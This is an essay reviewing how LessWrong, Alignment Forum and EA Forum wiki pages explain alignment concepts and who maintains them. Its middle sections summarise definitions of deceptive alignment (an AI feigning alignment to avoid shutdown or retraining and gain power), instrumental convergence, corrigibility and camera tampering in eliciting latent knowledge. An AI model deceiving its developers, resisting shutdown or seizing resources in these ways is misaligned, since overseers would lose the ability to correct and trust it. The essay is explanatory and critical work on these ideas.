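Branwen answered that a signed entry need not have a consensus entry above it. The example was "Reward is not the optimization target", a thesis about how training affects an AI's goals. The researcher who writes as TurnTrout could make a personal page under that name, and others could turn it into a shared page if the phrase became common. This lets a new concept have a page before its name is common. It is less help to a reader who finds three pages that divide the same problem differently and has to work out how they relate.

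In 2025, the team argued for lenses as a way to handle a different problem, deciding whose edits to accept. A team member described reading Wikipedia pages on familiar subjects and thinking "I could write a much better page". Rewriting a page takes a lot of work, and the previous editor will probably try to undo it. On LessWrong, a would-be editor can write a lens instead, which leaves the earlier text intact. The site orders lenses by likes, so a better version can eventually replace the original.

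| | Branwen's proposal | LessWrong's lenses |
|---|---|---|
| Where other versions appear | Below the consensus entry, all on one page | In tabs beside the main text |
| How the site orders them | By length, latest change or hidden votes | By public likes |
| How one becomes the main text | Someone copies it into the consensus entry | It gains more likes than the original |
| Smallest useful contribution | A note or a few links | In practice, usually a whole alternative page |

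Both designs protect individual authors, but Branwen's requires less work from them. A user with one objection to the corrigibility page could add a signed paragraph, whereas a lens suits someone prepared to explain the subject again. Lenses also don't address Habryka's objection, since each one belongs to an existing page. The new wiki-only pages come closer to doing so, because users can create one for any concept.

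Neither design can make people write. The team member who defended lenses added that a wiki faces the question of which edits to accept only after it has solved the problem of "does anyone care about this wiki?" Branwen's prediction was about this problem, which Arbital had already failed to solve.

There appears to be no public count of the lenses users have written since the import. According to the edit log of the Alignment Forum's corrigibility page, two users made five small changes to the main text between 20 February and 23 March 2025, the largest adding 119 characters. The log shows no new lens by a user in those weeks. One page over one month is very little evidence, but small edits to a single shared text are what Branwen would have expected.

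## How well do the pages explain alignment, and who keeps them current?

After reading a good distillation, a newcomer should be able to state the idea, describe the main disagreement about it and choose what to read next. LessWrong's pages on six central alignment concepts mostly explain the idea, but they include less about who disputes it, and on some pages readers have to find an introduction among a hundred or more posts. Users keep adding posts, but the explanations above them have hardly changed since early 2025.

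Three of the six pages are LessWrong's *Instrumental convergence*, the long Alignment Forum article on corrigibility and LessWrong's short page on mesa-optimization. The other three are also on LessWrong. *Inner Alignment* covers the problem of getting a model that has become an optimizer to pursue the objective its developers trained it on. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* is about getting a model to report facts it has worked out but its developers cannot see. *Deceptive Alignment* deals with AI systems that only pretend to be aligned. We cannot estimate a rate for the whole site from these six pages, because they were picked by hand and the site has many hundreds.

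| Concept | Date of text | Words | Last edit | Posts | Main reading named in the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instrumental convergence | April 2026 | 4,700 | February 2025 | About 120 | Papers by Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom |
| Corrigibility | March 2026 | 1,800 | March 2025 | 216 in August 2026 | Has a section for further reading |
| Mesa-optimization | November 2026 | 200 | March 2023 or later | About 130 in June 2026 | "Risks from Learned Optimization", by Evan Hubinger and colleagues |
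| Inner alignment | October 2026 | 470 | December 2024 | 141 on the Alignment Forum alone in January 2026 | The same paper by Hubinger and colleagues |
| Eliciting latent knowledge | November 2026 | 130 | January 2025 | About 110 in June 2026 | A report by the Alignment Research Center (ARC) |
| Deceptive alignment | October 2025 | 70 | October 2024 | At least seven added in spring 2025 | None, only related tags |

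The edit dates are approximate. In May 2025, the mirror site GreaterWrong listed the last edit to LessWrong's mesa-optimization page as September 2022, but its June 2026 copy lists it as March 2023. None of the six texts covers work from 2025 or 2026.

### Strong and weak definitions

The deceptive alignment page has the best short definition. It describes a misaligned AI that "temporarily acts aligned in order to deceive its creators or its training process", which covers what the AI does, why, and that the good behavior won't last. The next sentence adds that the AI likely does this to avoid shutdown or retraining and to gain the power that people would give an aligned system. The page also gives the other common name, scheming.

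The page on eliciting latent knowledge starts badly, with "Eliciting Latent Knowledge is an open problem in AI safety." Corrigibility and inner alignment are also open problems. A reader who sees only the hover preview may learn only that the problem is unsolved.

The explanation comes later, in a passage from ARC's report. Suppose developers train a model to predict what cameras will show, then search for actions whose predicted footage looks good. Some of those actions tamper with the cameras so that they show happy people whatever is really happening. The model may "know" about the tampering, but the footage doesn't show it. The problem is how to train the model to report the tampering. A newcomer who reads this far can state the idea, and moving one sentence of the passage to the top of the page would fix the preview.

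*Instrumental convergence* begins with a story about an explorer on a distant planet who finds giant pipes and superconducting cables. The explorer can't tell what the machine is for, but can guess that someone built it, because many different goals would require moving matter and energy efficiently. The page later defines a strategy, such as gathering resources, as convergent if it seems that at least 90% of the goals an agent could have would lead to a best plan that includes it.

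The article then explains that testing such a claim means comparing the strategy with the alternatives, not just with doing nothing. Paying $20,000 for a plane ticket would get someone to San Francisco, but it is a poor strategy for almost any goal if another seller charges $400. Similarly, trading with people and respecting their property might help an AI make paperclips, but it is not a convergent strategy if seizing everything would produce more of them. A patient reader will learn to spot bad arguments for convergence, but at 4,700 words the article is too long to be a good place to look up the term.

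The Effective Altruism Forum's *Instrumental convergence thesis* is a much quicker introduction to the same idea. It defines the thesis in one sentence and names three of the shared goals in the next: self-preservation, goal preservation and resource acquisition. This is enough for a reader to state the thesis, but not to judge it.

The inner alignment page has two definitions. One covers only mesa-optimizers, while the broader one covers the problem of aiming AI optimizers "at any objective function at all". The page's main machine-learning example is goal misgeneralization, in which two goals happen to coincide in the training data, the model learns the wrong one, and nobody notices until the goals lead to different behavior in deployment. The example is clear, but a model could presumably learn the wrong goal without being an optimizer, which makes the first definition seem too narrow.

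### Disagreements and further reading

*Inner Alignment* explains the limits of its concept more openly than the other pages do. It distinguishes inner alignment from outer alignment, the problem of choosing the right objective, but notes that the two are not a strict dichotomy. Even experienced researchers often cannot tell which kind of failure they are looking at.

The corrigibility article covers one design dispute, over whether a corrigible AI should actively help people correct it, for example by rebuilding a broken shutdown button. The article leaves this stronger form out of the main requirement because people might prefer an AI that is passive about its own shutdown. But *Jan Kulveit's corrigibility thoughts distilled*, a 2023 post by a user called brook, notes that alignment writers use "corrigible" in many ways.

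The text of the mesa-optimization page doesn't mention any dispute over its claim that a learned optimizer "will not typically be trying to do the exact same thing" that its developers want. The most-discussed post in the list below the text, with 200 comments, is "Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom", which attacks a common reason for expecting such a mismatch. The *Instrumental convergence* page answers misreadings of the thesis at length, such as the idea that every agent must have a separate drive to acquire resources, but criticism of the thesis itself appears only in the post list, which includes "Against Instrumental Convergence" from 2018 and "A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence" from 2025.

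How easily a newcomer finds the next thing to read depends on the votes that order each page's list of posts. The list on the AI Alignment Forum's *Inner Alignment* page works well, starting with two posts from the sequence that introduced the term, followed by "Inner Alignment: Explain like I'm 12 Edition". The same beginner's guide is 28th in the mesa-optimization list. Under eliciting latent knowledge, ARC's original report comes first, but the shorter introductions and summaries, of which there are at least four, all rank below fiftieth. In March 2026, the first entry under corrigibility was a link to a piece of online fiction.

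A sentence naming the primary reference in each page's text could solve this without more votes. The mesa-optimization page has one in its opening paragraph, so its readers don't depend on the list.

### New posts under old explanations

A page's list of posts can be up to date without containing anything worth reading. The mesa-optimization list had eight posts from 2026 by June, and none had more than one point. One post, "Untitled Draft", appears under mesa-optimization, corrigibility and instrumental convergence. The list under eliciting latent knowledge is better. Its five posts from 2026 had between 6 and 87 points, and three of them are about the same new method, split personality training. Someone returning to the subject would want to know about that method, but the page's text doesn't mention it.

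Old explanations do the most harm where they describe the state of the technology. According to *Instrumental convergence*, machine-learning systems "As of 2016" did not seem capable enough to show the phenomenon. That was reasonable at the time but is useless as a guide to models in 2026. The corrigibility list already included a 2023 post that tested language models for shutdown avoidance. The instrumental convergence article also still ends with to-do notes, such as a reminder to write a tutorial on the paperclip maximizer. The corrigibility article has a placeholder, "explain utility indifference", although LessWrong already has a separate page on it.

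The move to LessWrong also made the text look newer than it is. The Social Science Research Council's MediaWell library lists the article as Yudkowsky (2025), *Instrumental Convergence*, which dates the argument about nine years too late.

Terms also go out of date. LessWrong notes in its reading list of Arbital articles that "context disaster", meaning good behavior in training that fails in deployment, is now called "misgeneralization". A newcomer who knows only the new term would not think to search for the old one. But renaming the page would lose something, because the two ideas don't match exactly. *Inner Alignment* attributes misgeneralization to a change in the data, whereas the Arbital page emphasizes growth in intelligence. It would be better to list the other names on the page, as the mesa-optimization page does.

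Readers sometimes correct an explanation. An earlier version of LessWrong's inner alignment page summed up the concept as "Is the model trying to do what humans want it to do?" A commenter objected, apparently to this wording, that an AI can be inner aligned and still misaligned if its developers get outer alignment wrong. According to the page's comments, an editor then removed the passage.

### Why so few people edit

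Some time after importing the old wiki, the LessWrong team tried to attract editors by letting users vote on individual edits, with the karma going to the editor. The team hoped this would encourage people to write "timeless content" and help readers judge which pages were worth their time. Each page also gained a list of contributors, ordered by the karma they had earned there, and hovering over a name highlighted that person's passages. Users could vote on past edits too. One upvoted an edit from twelve years earlier, and another went through two months of wiki activity and voted on it.

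The five edits that users made to the Alignment Forum's corrigibility page in early 2025 earned only 4, 2, 1, 1 and 1 points. One post listed on the same page, a critique of how Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models handles corrigibility, had 123 points within days of its publication in March 2026. The edits were tiny and hardly deserved more, but upkeep consists largely of such edits. Larger contributions take time; Brook spent about three hours expanding a comment on corrigibility into a readable post. By 2025, the team had concluded that edit voting hadn't worked.

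In 2023, LessWrong users discussed why almost nobody was editing the wiki and what might change that. Some blamed the software, which lacked standard wiki tools such as automatic lists of the pages that link to a page, or a quick way to undo someone else's edit. One user argued that without such tools, people can't protect their work from bad changes, so they have less reason to put effort into it.

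Others thought the wiki was too hard to find. One of them rarely read tag pages and would look for a high-karma post on a concept instead. Several wanted wiki edits to appear in the site's feeds, but the team had already added them, along with the votes, to the page of all recent posts. In 2025 a commenter on the Arbital import was still asking for an easy-to-find feed of recent changes, arguing that such a feed is where any community of editors gathers.

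In *Improving the LessWrong Wiki*, Nathan Young used a wiki page that anyone could edit to collect a list of features the wiki lacked. The list included karma for pages, disputed changes shown beside the text, and a search box that opens when a writer types two square brackets. LessWrong has since added likes for pages, which work much like page karma.

But missing tools probably weren't the main problem. One person in the 2023 discussion had created a page early on, got into a long argument with the site's developers about it, and stayed away afterwards. Another user did not see why LessWrong needed its own wiki when important topics could go on Wikipedia. A third had written several pages alone and found it a slog. When someone suggested karma or thank-you pages, this contributor replied that they wanted colleagues more than thanks. Votes on edits may have made so little difference because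 they can't provide colleagues.

### A lead editor

When the EA Forum's wiki began, writing it was the job of Pablo, who had edited Wikipedia for 17 years. Pablo had first spent a few months adding effective altruism topics to Wikipedia and was disappointed with the results. A grant then paid for a trial of a separate wiki. In a discussion on the EA Forum, Pablo acknowledged that earlier attempts at such a wiki had failed, and estimated about a 65% chance of either staying on full-time for five years or finding a suitable replacement.

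An anonymous critic thought the organizers were underestimating the work involved. At the critic's former employer, an internal wiki had gone out of date very quickly, and it stayed useful only because maintaining it became part of people's jobs. Aaron, who worked on the wiki for the Centre for Effective Altruism, replied that company wikis are full of details like passwords and menu names that become wrong, which rarely happens to an article on a concept. Aaron guessed that volunteers could keep the wiki barely alive in 15–20 hours a month. For it to flourish, Aaron estimated 125 hours a month, assuming 500 articles that each need three hours of work a year.

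At that rate, the 573 pages LessWrong imported in 2020 would need about 143 hours a month, close to a full-time job. This estimate depends on Aaron's guess, but five small edits in a month seem like very little by comparison.

Aaron's distinction holds for definitions, which age slowly. It fails when an article on a concept also describes current technology, as *Instrumental convergence* does. Facts about organizations also go out of date on the EA Forum. In February 2026, its *LessWrong* article still gave LessWrong's funding as of July 2022.

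Having a lead editor seems to have produced more consistent pages. Pablo made seven of the ten logged edits to the EA Forum's page on instrumental convergence, including additions of 224 and 315 characters. The page has a concise definition, a bibliography and links to related entries. However, this arrangement depends heavily on one person and on whoever pays for that person's time.

### AI writers

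Claude writes every page of Ozzie Gooen's Longterm Wiki, a reference on AI safety and the long-term future. A basic page costs about $3–6 and a better one perhaps $10–30, so 573 basic pages would cost roughly $1,700–3,400. By contrast, Arbital's founders found that a good explanation could take a person ten hours to write.

Pages that take little effort to write still have to be checked. These include many percentages and letter grades, and Gooen warns that any without a citation may be Claude's guess. Terminology also varies from page to page, which is a serious fault in a reference on alignment, where several terms have similar meanings. Someone who knows the subject would have to find and fix the inconsistencies.

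Under rules it published in March 2026, LessWrong requires post authors to put text that an AI wrote or substantially edited into a labeled block. Software rejects posts that score too high on a test for AI-written text outside those blocks. The announcement mentions tags only in a footnote about saving drafts and doesn't say whether the rules apply to wiki pages.

The team's main reason for the rules applies only partly to a wiki. The team wants a post to be a person's testimony, so that its author can explain their confidence if a reader asks, and a definition edited by several people isn't one person's testimony. But one moderator also argued that anyone who publishes a statement implicitly vouches for it as worth reading. That reason applies to a reference page at least as much as to a post.

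The rules do allow people to write up facts and arguments that an AI helped them find, so they would permit a more modest use of AI that a user proposed in the 2023 discussion. A language model would compare each wiki page with each post filed under it and write one sentence on what the post adds. The user guessed that doing this for the whole site with GPT-4 would cost about $5,000. On the page about eliciting latent knowledge, the model should flag the posts on split personality training, and an editor could then decide whether to add a sentence about the method.
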